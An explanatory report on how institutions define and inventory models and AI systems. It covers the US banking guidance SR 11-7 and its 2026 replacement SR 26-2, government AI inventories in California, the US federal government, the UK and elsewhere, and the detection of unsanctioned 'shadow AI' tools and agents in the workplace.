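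The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, set out how banks are expected to manage the risks of using models. The Fed issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks' models had underestimated how far investments would lose value together and too few independent people had challenged them.

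In April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which defines a model more narrowly and demands much less.

### The 2011 guidance

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert opinions as long as the output was a number. A credit officer's points table would probably have qualified, even though its weights came from experience and it only added up points.

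The guidance divided a model into input, processing and reporting components, all of which needed checking. A correct formula can still mislead a bank if it uses last year's prices, or if the report leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. In its version of the guidance, the FDIC singled out spreadsheets and small databases that staff had built themselves as "particularly prone to model risk".

The agencies expected each bank to keep an inventory of models it was using, was developing or had recently retired. They also expected it to have its models validated, generally by staff who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. The validators would examine the model's design, monitor it in use and compare its estimates with what happened. If a credit model predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 450 defaulted, they would have to find out whether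 the economy or the model had caused the difference. The bank had to review every model at least once a year, and it was not supposed to rely freely on one with serious faults.

The agencies didn't want to leave validation to a model's users, because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Validators also needed enough influence to get a model changed. JPMorgan's reviewers, for example, approved the value-at-risk spreadsheets on a promise of later automation instead of requiring the change first.

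### What it cost to call something a model

According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, SR 11-7 led banks to invest heavily in regular validation, documentation and separate reporting lines. Orrick gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows why the boundary mattered. Suppose a bank has 300 calculations that it could call either models or tools. If a first validation takes 15 working days and an annual review takes three, calling them all models would take 4,500 days of work at the start, or about 20 years for one person, and then 900 days a year. People who had not built the calculations would have to do most of this work.

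Calling them "tools" or "calculators" would avoid most of that cost. SR 11-7 said that more qualitative methods outside the definition should have rigorous controls too, but it did not specify them in nearly as much detail as the controls for models.

The definition left plenty of room for such arguments. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), from another law firm, says the definition could cover a wide range of quantitative tools, and that banks had been uncertain which ones triggered the full set of duties. In 2021 the agencies answered part of the question for systems that detect money laundering. They said that a simple stand-alone tool that flagged transactions on a single factor was not a model, and neither was a system that only added up cash transactions across branches for a required report. Whether other systems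 of this kind were models depended on the bank.

This is evidence of confusion and expense, but it doesn't show that banks relabelled models to save money. Some banks and examiners evidently erred toward strictness. Orrick reports complaints that they were applying the guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

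### What changed in 2026

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of method | Any quantitative method | A "complex" quantitative method |
| Theories it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical | Statistical, economic or financial |
| Simple arithmetic and fixed rules | No exclusion | Out, if no such theory lies behind the rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out |
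| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "common industry practice" |
| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Validators | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Enough independence to be objective |
| Size of bank | No threshold, except the FDIC's $1 billion from 2017 | Mainly above $30 billion in assets |
| Ignoring the guidance | Not formally binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |

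Under the new guidance, a method must be complex to qualify as a model, but the guidance does not define "complex". It also lists complexity as one of several things that make a model riskier, along with the model's assumptions and the quality of its data, so more complex models deserve closer attention.

SR 26-2 includes another way to reduce the work, which seems better suited to the problem. A bank judges how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the output. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for changes that would make it matter more. A pricing formula that started on one small product could stay on the list with little work, and someone would notice when the bank extended it to all its mortgages. But the bank rates only models for materiality, so a calculation that doesn't meet the definition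 gets no rating, however much money depends on it.

The agencies also changed their definition of model risk. In 2011 they defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences", such as financial loss, bad decisions or damage to the bank's reputation. In 2026 they narrowed this to adverse financial consequences. Both definitions mainly concern harm to the bank, so a model that wrongly refuses loans to good customers matters chiefly because the bank loses business or gets sued.

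The promise of no supervisory criticism is limited by a footnote that allows the agencies to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of models. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner who finds an untested model can presumably still object, but only by showing that the lack of testing endangers the bank or breaks a law.

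This should give banks less reason to dispute the definition. A bank gains little by relabelling a model if it can keep the label and skip the annual review without penalty. Its main reason to validate a model is then to avoid losses of its own, which will often be enough for a trading model but less often for one whose mistakes harm customers.

### Four tools under both definitions

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses a pricing spreadsheet, a fraud filter, a credit score and an AI agent.

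The spreadsheet sets the interest rate on business loans. It adds the bank's cost of borrowing (4%), its running costs (1.2%), the expected loss (0.9%) and a profit margin (1%). The expected loss is the chance of default (2%) multiplied by the share of the loan that the bank would then lose (45%). The rate comes to 7.1%.

In 2011 this calculation was probably a model, because it used financial assumptions to produce an estimate. Under SR 26-2 the bank can call it simple arithmetic. An examiner could reply that expected loss is a concept from financial theory, but would still have to argue that one multiplication and three additions are "complex". If someone accidentally deleted the expected loss, the bank would charge 6.2% and undercharge by $18 million a year on $2 billion of loans.

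A spreadsheet can count as a model. One that valued stock options with a standard pricing formula probably would, and so would JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheets, because the calculation is based on statistical theory.

The fraud filter holds any card payment above $2,000 from a country where the customer has never shopped. Its status was unclear in 2011, since "hold" is not obviously a quantitative estimate. The 2021 statement didn't settle this, because it concerned money laundering and single-factor tools, and this filter uses two factors. Under SR 26-2, the filter is out of scope if the fraud team chose $2,000 from experience. If an analyst chose it by fitting a statistical model to past frauds, a statistical theory arguably underpins the filter's design, and the bank can no longer rely on the exclusion for fixed rules. It could still argue that the filter isn't complex. As with the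 two points tables in the EU, the rule itself doesn't show where the number came from.

The credit score is a logistic regression fitted to past loans. It is a model under both definitions, because it applies statistical theory and few banks would call it simple arithmetic. But at an American bank with $20 billion in assets, SR 26-2 would generally not apply to it unless the bank was unusually exposed to model risk. The OCC has also withdrawn its separate 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. German banks read the EU's guidelines as putting the same regression outside the AI Act.

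The agent uses a language model to read a company's accounts and draft a credit memo, the document in which a loan officer recommends whether to lend. A memo is text, not a quantitative estimate, so the bank could have argued under the 2011 guidance that the agent was not a model. That argument would have been weaker if the agent also estimated the chance of repayment. Under SR 26-2, the agent is out of scope regardless of what it produces.

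| Tool | Model in 2011? | Model in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing spreadsheet | Probably | Probably not |
| Fraud filter | Unclear | No, if staff chose the rules from experience |
| Credit-scoring regression | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent that drafts credit memos | Unclear | No |

Excluding AI agents could have an odd effect when a bank combines or replaces tools. If the agent looks up the regression's score, the regression still counts as a model, but the agent that chooses its inputs does not. If the bank replaced the regression with a language model that estimated defaults directly, the guidance would no longer cover the estimate, even though the new method would be much harder to explain. The wording permits this, although the agencies surely did not intend to reward it and lending law would still apply.

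Orrick advises banks to reassess their model inventories, since the new definition may exclude simple rule-based systems, spreadsheet calculations and methods that rely on qualitative inputs. A bank's inventory could therefore shrink after April 2026 even if the bank kept using everything on it. An examiner could track the change by asking which entries the bank had removed and why, though SR 26-2 doesn't call for banks to keep a record of this.

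### Reasons for the change, and objections

The agencies wanted to cut work that did little to reduce risk. The OCC (2026) described the new guidance as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and to fit examinations to each bank's risks. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). He added that examiners had often judged banks' AI under a framework that predated generative AI.

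The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". That reason has some merit, because the old validation methods suit a regression, which gives the same answer to the same inputs and makes predictions that a bank can compare with defaults. A language model may produce a differently worded memo each time, its supplier may change the model without notice, and there is no single correct memo to compare the output with. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that no fixed framework could keep up, and that the exclusion doesn't mean these tools need no governance.

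But novelty and rapid change are also reasons to watch a technology more closely. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly and was slowing careful banks down, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who answers for the result. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), some state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from federal regulators, who spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance.

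The usual reply is that banks must manage all their risks, whether or not a model causes them. SR 26-2 tells banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for anything it leaves out, and Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative AI is therefore not exempt from supervision. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools they can use.

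Examiners seem to be asking banks about AI. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that regulators were questioning banks about human oversight, suppliers and plans for failures. One of its unnamed sources said AI came up in every bank examination. The regulators were trying to understand how banks used the technology and were not yet telling them what to do.

The general duty to manage risk sensibly is a fair answer to the claim that nobody is watching, but it leaves more to the individual examiner than SR 11-7 did. SR 11-7 called for banks to list each model and have an independent person test it, and an examiner could check whether they had. The general duty doesn't settle whether the credit-memo agent belongs on a list, or who should test it before the bank uses it, so a bank could have an excellent model inventory that includes no AI agents.

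Supervisors may also find it harder to challenge what a bank counts as a model. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. These policies are separate from SR 26-2 but affect the same examiners.

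### The request for information, and what came instead

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised a request for information "in the near future" on how banks manage model risk, and particularly on their use of generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it since. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists a September consultation on the risks of relying on outside suppliers, but no such request.

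The agencies already invited comments on AI in 2021, asking how banks governed and controlled it and whether further guidance would help, according to Banking Exchange's *Regulators reviewing money laundering artificial intelligence rules*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has since called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", as Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) notes.

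In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' AI, mainly the generative and agentic kinds that SR 26-2 leaves out. Following an executive order, the OCC calls the technology "Super Intelligence", a term that also covers AI's "promise" and "potential". The framework suggests ranking a system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

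That reasoning fits poorly with the definition the OCC had adopted seven months earlier. The fraud filter can stop a customer's payment without human approval, while the credit-memo agent only writes a draft for a loan officer. By the November framework's logic, the filter may deserve more attention. But SR 26-2 excludes the filter as a fixed rule, and the framework is aimed mostly at generative and agentic systems, so the filter could fall under neither document unless an examiner classifies it as an agent.

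The framework partly closes the gap for the agent. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a complete inventory may support a bank's governance of AI, and that the inventory may record who owns each system and how much it can do by itself. Some of the principles for validating models may also be useful. The wording is permissive because the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks. But it describes what examiners could ask about, so banks have some reason to prepare answers.

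Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published something similar in September, with questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them presumably well below SR 26-2's $30 billion threshold.

Supervisors abroad have their own rules, such as the UK's SS1/23 and Canada's Guideline E-23, and CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. A bank that operates in several countries may therefore have to keep a calculation on its inventory to satisfy one supervisor, even if another no longer expects it to be listed.

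## Government inventories and what they left out

Governments publish many of their AI inventories, whereas banks show their model inventories to almost nobody but their examiners. Journalists, auditors and researchers can therefore compare a government list with what they already know an agency uses. These comparisons are some of the best evidence of how complete the inventories are, although they can reveal a missing system only if somebody outside the agency has heard of it.

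### From an email to a published entry

A 2023 law requires California's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, buy, develop or propose. The law defines a system as high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The latest list includes a Thomson Reuters fraud detector that the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) uses to sort unemployment claims into high, medium and low risk.

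California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, which came out in June 2026, describes the procedure. For EDD's fraud detector, it works like this:

1. The technology department emails every state agency about its duty to report, and then sends detailed instructions.
2. EDD's chief information officer, or someone of similar rank, compares EDD's systems with the legal definition.
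3. EDD fills in a survey form on the fraud detector, covering the decision it supports, the people it affects, the data it uses and the measures that limit its risks.
4. The technology department checks that the form is complete and prepares questions. It asks, for example, whether anyone has switched on the automated features, and whether staff act on the output immediately or weigh it in a longer review.
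5. The two departments meet. EDD either confirms that the system is high-risk or withdraws it and gives a written reason.
6. The technology department adds the confirmed system to the inventory and reports it to two committees of the legislature.

The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* offers limited help to an official who is unsure how to read the law at the second step. It tells agencies to ask their own lawyers and gives three worked examples, including an AI system that recommends approving or denying benefits.

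According to EDD's published entry, the tool uses criminal records and mobile device locations, and a person reviews everything it produces. EDD says it monitors false positives but gives no rate. It promises to analyze bias thoroughly if its internal reviews detect any. The technology department's procedure confirms that a safeguard exists on paper but doesn't require anyone to test it.

Officials also interviewed only the agencies that had declared a high-risk system. Of the 175 agencies that returned the survey, ten declared at least one. The other 165 reported none, and the report describes no check on those answers, although agencies could add a system after the deadline. The procedure is therefore much better at removing systems that were wrongly declared than at finding those that were wrongly omitted.

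### California's empty first list

California's first inventory, published in January 2025, contained no systems. Of 204 agencies, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system (California Department of Technology, *High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025).

CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California's government, pointed to two agencies whose answers were hard to believe. The prison system scored most inmates on their risk of reoffending, using tools that included COMPAS, which critics had accused of racial bias. The Employment Development Department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays after Thomson Reuters software gave them fraud scores. About 600,000 of those claims later turned out to be legitimate.

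Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law for themselves. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said. He added that even when an agency had a contract for a product, the technology department did not know whether or how the agency used it.

Meanwhile, state legislative staff had estimated that a bill requiring assessments of agencies' algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The bill covered "consequential decisions", so its scope could have differed somewhat from the inventory's. But the difference in wording seems too small to explain why the state had no systems to list in the inventory when it expected assessments to cost that much.

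The second inventory lists six systems in use:

| System | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Prisons and parole agents | Suggests a rehabilitation plan after a 74-question interview |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Prisons and parole agents | Predicts rearrest from age, gender and criminal record |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Parole agents | Recommends a response to parole violations, and whether to end parole |
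| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin's AI detector | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's essay |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detector | EDD | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud |

The static risk assessment runs from 1 to 5, and a prisoner who scores 5 cannot join the programmes that let people finish their sentences in the community. The university acknowledges in its entry on Turnitin that studies have found false positives, especially for students who are not native English speakers.

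KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story, notes that the prison system has used COMPAS for at least a decade. The legal definition was the same in both years, so the prison system's first answer was almost certainly wrong. If one of the six systems was in use in 2024 and met the definition, the first inventory captured 0% of the systems it should have listed. The second inventory's coverage is unknown because nobody has counted the systems that meet the definition.

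According to KPBS, the technology department's report attributes the longer list to examining the responses more thoroughly, including by meeting with agencies. If the department met only with agencies that had already declared something, that can't be the whole explanation, because the meetings could confirm EDD's entry but wouldn't explain why EDD made one. Publicity may have mattered more, since CalMatters had named the tools at both EDD and the prison system a year earlier.

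### The entries that agencies withdrew

Six other agencies declared seven systems and then withdrew them. Most of the reasons look sound. The transport department's two tools support general research on traffic, and no decision about an individual depends on them. A science museum's camera system has AI features, but the museum keeps them switched off. The finance department had listed software that analyses legislative bills. All these entries were probably included by mistake, and the interviews led to their removal.

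Two of the withdrawals are harder to judge. The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a system called "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", saying it only compiles data, which the law exempts. The name suggests data analytics and modelling, which the law covers. The state's health care information department withdrew a funding portal, saying it does not use machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. If the portal decides eligibility by fixed rules, it escapes the definition because of how it works, as Robodebt's averaging would have done. The technology department agreed with all seven withdrawals but published only a short paragraph on each, so an outsider cannot check them.

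The paragraphs also show that agencies can narrow a definition when they apply it. The transport department wrote that one tool did not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions. The word "substantially" is not in the law, although adding it made no difference in that case. The technology department's question about whether staff act on an output immediately also tends to narrow the definition, because a score that prompts a longer review still assists the decision. At least one agency, EDD, kept to the broader wording. It listed its fraud detector even though it described the tool as one of many factors in assessing a claim.

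### What stayed off California's list

California's law does not apply to the courts, the legislature, the University of California or most boards. It also leaves out local governments and school districts, although police forces and teachers are among the heavier users of such tools. The list of who must report also confuses people. CalMatters wrote that Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, did not have to take part, but both of the technology department's reports include it among the agencies surveyed.

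The law covers any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect and names six areas only as examples. The second report notes that tax is not one of them. An official at a tax agency might therefore conclude that a tool for choosing whom to audit is out of scope, but that reading would be doubtful. Unemployment insurance isn't one of the six areas either, and EDD's tool is in the inventory.

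KPBS identifies several missing generative AI projects, including a tool for state employees who help businesses with their taxes, the state university's version of ChatGPT, and Poppy, an assistant that drafts documents and researches policy for state staff. Many of these uses probably fall outside the definition, which requires a score, classification, recommendation or other simplified output that helps decide something about a person. Asking Poppy whether a claimant qualified for a benefit would come much closer to meeting it.

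The governor has separately ordered an inventory of high-risk generative AI. When CalMatters asked for a copy, the technology department refused and called disclosure an unnecessary security risk. Some of the missing systems may be in that inventory, which the public can't see.

### What federal auditors found

Each US federal agency compiles its own inventory, submits it to OMB and publishes a version on its website. OMB checks the submissions against the fields it requires, and GAO audits some of them later.

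Many of the faults GAO found in 15 of the 20 inventories for fiscal year 2022 were clerical. In its full report, GAO describes 13 agencies that left out required details, such as who was responsible for a use. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the official options fit.

Other errors made the inventories too long. Nine agencies listed a total of 277 research uses that the instructions told them to leave out. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Department of Homeland Security officials reviewed all 21 of their department's entries before publication without confirming that any of them was AI, according to FedScoop's *DHS’s initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity use case that wasn’t AI*. They relied on the department's component agencies for that, and at least one cybersecurity tool on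 the list turned out not to be AI.

The audit also recorded the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, as having no uses of AI. But in May 2026, GAO reported that the SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. SBA officials had missed the tool because they looked for AI only in the office of the chief information officer.

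The SBA then improved its search but still failed to publish an inventory. In 2024 it introduced an agency-wide form and compiled an internal list of 21 uses, some of them already abandoned or never deployed. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. It did not, and officials could not tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. In March 2025 the agency paused all its AI. It published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, six weeks late, listing seven uses, all at an early stage.

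The public inventory therefore never showed the uses that the SBA had compiled in 2024. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list discontinued uses for one more year, but it describes these as uses that appeared in the previous year's inventory. Read literally, the guidance does not require an agency to list a discontinued use that it had failed to report earlier, so that use could end without ever becoming public.

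### NASA's research projects

NASA's inventory shows how much a count can depend on the exemption for research. NASA listed 390 AI uses for fiscal year 2022, and GAO criticised it and other agencies for including research. NASA then listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025.

The 2024 instructions exempted research unless it influenced decisions about individuals or the agency had approved it for operational use. The 2025 instructions narrowed the exemption by also requiring agencies to list research aimed at developing AI applications for their own use. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use of AI had not changed much. The new total reflected the changed requirements and feedback on the previous year's list.

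A reader who saw only NASA's totals might think the agency had nearly abandoned AI and then adopted it again within a year. The Department of Energy's total also fluctuated. It rose in 2023 after a clarification of what counted as research, fell in 2024, and more than quadrupled to 340 reported uses in 2025.

### Why growth is both 69% and 105%

The federal inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the growth since 2024 as 105%, while Brookings gives it as 69%. They start from different totals for 2024:

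3,611 ÷ 1,757 = 2.05, or growth of 105%

3,611 ÷ 2,133 = 1.69, or growth of 69%

The smaller total comes from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) as it stood on 17 December 2024, one day after the deadline, when 37 agencies had reported. By 23 January 2025, OMB's updated page covered 41 agencies. The four late additions were the Department of Justice with 240 uses, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. Their 376 uses account for the entire difference between the two totals.

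The 69% figure is better because the 105% figure counts everything those four agencies already had as growth. The delay also hid some of the riskiest uses. The number of uses flagged as affecting people's rights or safety rose from 227 to 351 between the two dates, and all 124 additional uses belonged to the Department of Justice.

Without NASA, the total rose about 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. Some of that increase also reflects changes in reporting. Nine agencies listed uses for the first time in 2025, and OMB had clarified its instructions. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the overall increase probably came from better reporting, new uses and NASA.

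The total also doesn't measure how much AI the government uses. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents, writing code, summarising reports and unlocking phones with facial recognition. An agency can report such a use once even if many offices have it, but must report any high-impact use individually. More than three-quarters of the large agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an OMB official said in April 2026. This is probably the most widespread use of AI in the government, and it barely affects the total.

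The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories, and other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems. Brookings adds that the inventories don't account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team the Trump administration set up in 2025. Agencies may also withhold uses that the law exempts from public disclosure. OMB tells them not to use this exemption to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. It also tells them to lean towards including a use when they are unsure whether to report it, but each agency makes all these judgements about its own systems.

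### The UK's transparency records

The UK government publishes a record for each tool, using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). It introduced the template in November 2021, left its use voluntary at first, and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Government Digital Service, May 2025) counted 59 records, 53 of them from the previous twelve months, so the voluntary scheme had produced only about six in more than two years.

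The duty applies to tools that significantly influence a decision-making process with public effect, and to tools that interact directly with the public. A chatbot on a government website can be in scope even if it makes no decisions. The published records describe a tool that helps choose which garages inspectors should visit, another that automatically issues energy bill rebates, and the supercomputer that produces the national weather forecast.

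*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that the number of records had reached 125 by April 2026. Departments had also met a target to publish records for all their in-scope tools by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools they had identified by March 2025 and excluded the separate public bodies attached to departments.

*Working in the open*, a government progress page, describes the result as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, but meeting the target doesn't establish that. Each department searched for its own tools, and any it missed could not count against it. A department that had ten tools in scope, identified four and published all four would have met the target having published only 40% of its tools.

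The government enforces the standard mainly through spending controls. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) explains that the guidance on approving digital projects now tells departments to comply with the standard. This gives the centre of government some power over large purchases. However, the official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, says that a department seeking approval can satisfy the requirement by showing how it plans to publish a record. Spending controls are also unlikely to catch something like the welfare office's workbook, which an analyst could build without asking for money.

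Members of the public can apply some pressure through freedom of information law. Someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions about the AI tools it intended to describe in its ATRS records. The department refused, citing an exemption for information that a public body plans to publish later. In September 2025, the UK's information regulator ruled that the department could not use that exemption (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025). Requesters have to know enough to ask, and this one could point to the department's plan to publish.

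Police forces are outside the mandate because they are operationally independent of the government. Two police records had appeared by the time the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) answered a request about them in its *Response*. One covers a tool used by the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces, and the other covers a West Midlands Police analysis of sexual convictions.

### An earlier attempt with models

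The British government had already tried to list its important models. In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise after discovering that officials had miscalculated how much financial backing bidders should provide. The Treasury then asked departments to identify their business-critical models, meaning roughly those where an error could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. Departments named more than 500.

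The Treasury's 2013 review recommended a senior owner and suitable quality assurance for every such model. It also encouraged departments to keep their lists up to date and publish them. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, examined financial modelling in January 2022 and found that quality assurance was still uneven and that departments had not consistently published their lists.

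This is a discouraging precedent for the ATRS. The earlier exercise followed an expensive public failure and had the Treasury's backing, yet publishing the lists was still not routine nearly nine years later. Each department also decided which of its own models were critical, a weakness shared with the spreadsheet project at Chambers and Hamill's bank. The figure of 500 therefore depended on how departments understood the question as well as on how many models they had.

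### Voluntary entries and missing statements

The Dutch Algorithm Register, which held only 5% of the AI systems counted in the 2024 audit, was still voluntary at the start of 2026. Organisations break no registration rule by leaving systems out, so the low figure is a sign of poor coverage, not of non-compliance. Voluntary registration also makes comparisons between organisations misleading. A city with 20 entries may use no more algorithms than a city with none, and may just have been more willing to describe them.

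Australia requires federal agencies to publish a general statement about their use of AI. Six months after the policy took effect, researchers at ADM+S, an academic centre that studies automated decision-making, tried to find the statements. They began with basic internet searches, as a member of the public might, and then worked through official lists of agencies.

Region (2026), an Australian news site, quotes the researchers' finding of "several instances of outright non-compliance". Some agencies that used AI published statements that left out required points. The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the policy, considered some of the agencies out of scope, so an agency without a statement was not always breaking the rules. Even full compliance would not produce an inventory, because an agency can describe its general approach to AI without naming every system.

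### Telling the causes apart

A system can be missing from an inventory because the definition doesn't cover it, because the law exempts its owner or its purpose, because the people compiling the inventory don't know about it, or because they know about it and don't list it as required.

| Cause | Example | Has the agency broken the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A Californian portal that decides eligibility by fixed rules | No |
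| Exemption | AI at the Pentagon, in California's courts or in British police forces | No |
| Ignorance | The SBA's loan fraud tool before 2024 | Yes, but not knowingly |
| Non-compliance | The SBA's unpublished list of 21 uses | Yes |

The SBA appears twice because its problem changed. Until 2023, its officials didn't know which AI systems the agency had. A better search solved that problem, but a year later officials had a list and didn't publish it.

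NASA attributed the later increase in its inventory largely to the new reporting requirements, so most of the projects missing from its earlier total of 18 had probably been exempt. Ignorance and non-compliance therefore cannot explain that total. To learn about such projects, Congress or OMB has to change the exemption, as OMB did. A stricter audit against the old instructions might even have shortened NASA's list.

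EDD's first answer is the hardest to classify. Officials there may have left out the software because they mistakenly thought the definition did not cover a fraud score that only prompts further questions. EDD also refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying the information could help criminals. Somebody at EDD presumably knew, but may not have been the person who filled in the survey.

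## AI that staff use or build without telling anyone

An official who fills in an inventory form can list only the tools they know about. EDD's fraud detector came with a contract, so a determined official could have found it in the purchasing records, but much of the AI that people now use at work has no contract. AI tools that staff use or build for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge are usually called shadow AI. A manager may know about a tool without having approved it, and an approved product may contain AI that no manager knows about.

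### Four ways in

Suppose four things happen at the welfare office in one month, none of which gets an inventory entry unless somebody reports it. A clerk pastes an applicant's letter into a chatbot, using a personal account, and asks for a summary. The supplier of the case-management software releases an update with a button that suggests which files to open first. The analyst who built the fraud workbook asks a chatbot to turn it into a small program. The team that chases missing documents sets up an AI agent that reads the shared inbox and writes to applicants by itself.

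| Route | Records that could reveal it | What those records miss |
|---|---|---|
| Personal chatbot account | Network logs, expense claims | Use on a phone or at home, and free accounts that nobody claims for |
| AI feature in software already bought | The supplier's release notes, administrators' settings | Whether staff rely on the feature |
| Script or small application | Code repositories | Programs that staff keep on a laptop or shared drive |
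| A team's own agent | Sign-in data, network logs, scans of laptops | Agents that use an employee's login, or a model that runs on the laptop itself |

Sign-in data would reveal a clerk's chatbot account only if the clerk had opened it with a work login. A network log might show forty visits to the chatbot's website, but not whether the clerk was summarising applicants' letters or planning a holiday.

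Purchasing records are little help in finding the new button, because the office signed the contract years before the button existed. Many AI systems probably arrive this way. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses, cites a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive AI models. Of those, 79% relied on models from the company that supplied their patient records system, which is about half of all US hospitals. The hospitals that answered the survey evidently knew about these models, but their staff may not have. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares a European survey of workers with one of firms, both from 2024. In some groups, many firms reported using AI but few workers did, probably because the AI ran in the background. In fewer groups, workers reported more AI use than the firms' answers suggested, which is consistent with staff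 bringing their own tools. An organisation that asks only its managers, or only its staff, will therefore miss some of the AI in use.

The analyst's program is hard to find because a script of a few dozen lines has no installer, so it never appears on a list of installed software. It is also hard to classify. If it only adds up points, it doesn't contact an AI service when it runs. But if the chatbot suggested some of those points, the office can no longer say that a person wrote all the rules.

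### Looking for agents

An agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, other programs carry it out, and the model receives the result. Agents often act with the permissions of the person who started them, so their actions may appear in the sign-in data only as that employee's activity.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested whether a program on the laptop could do better. Looking for software that keeps a connection open to an outside service while running commands also catches a lot of ordinary software, including the tools programmers use to install other tools. For any agent, one can write what they call a behavioural twin, the same script connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. The two simple behavioural rules they tried flagged every twin.

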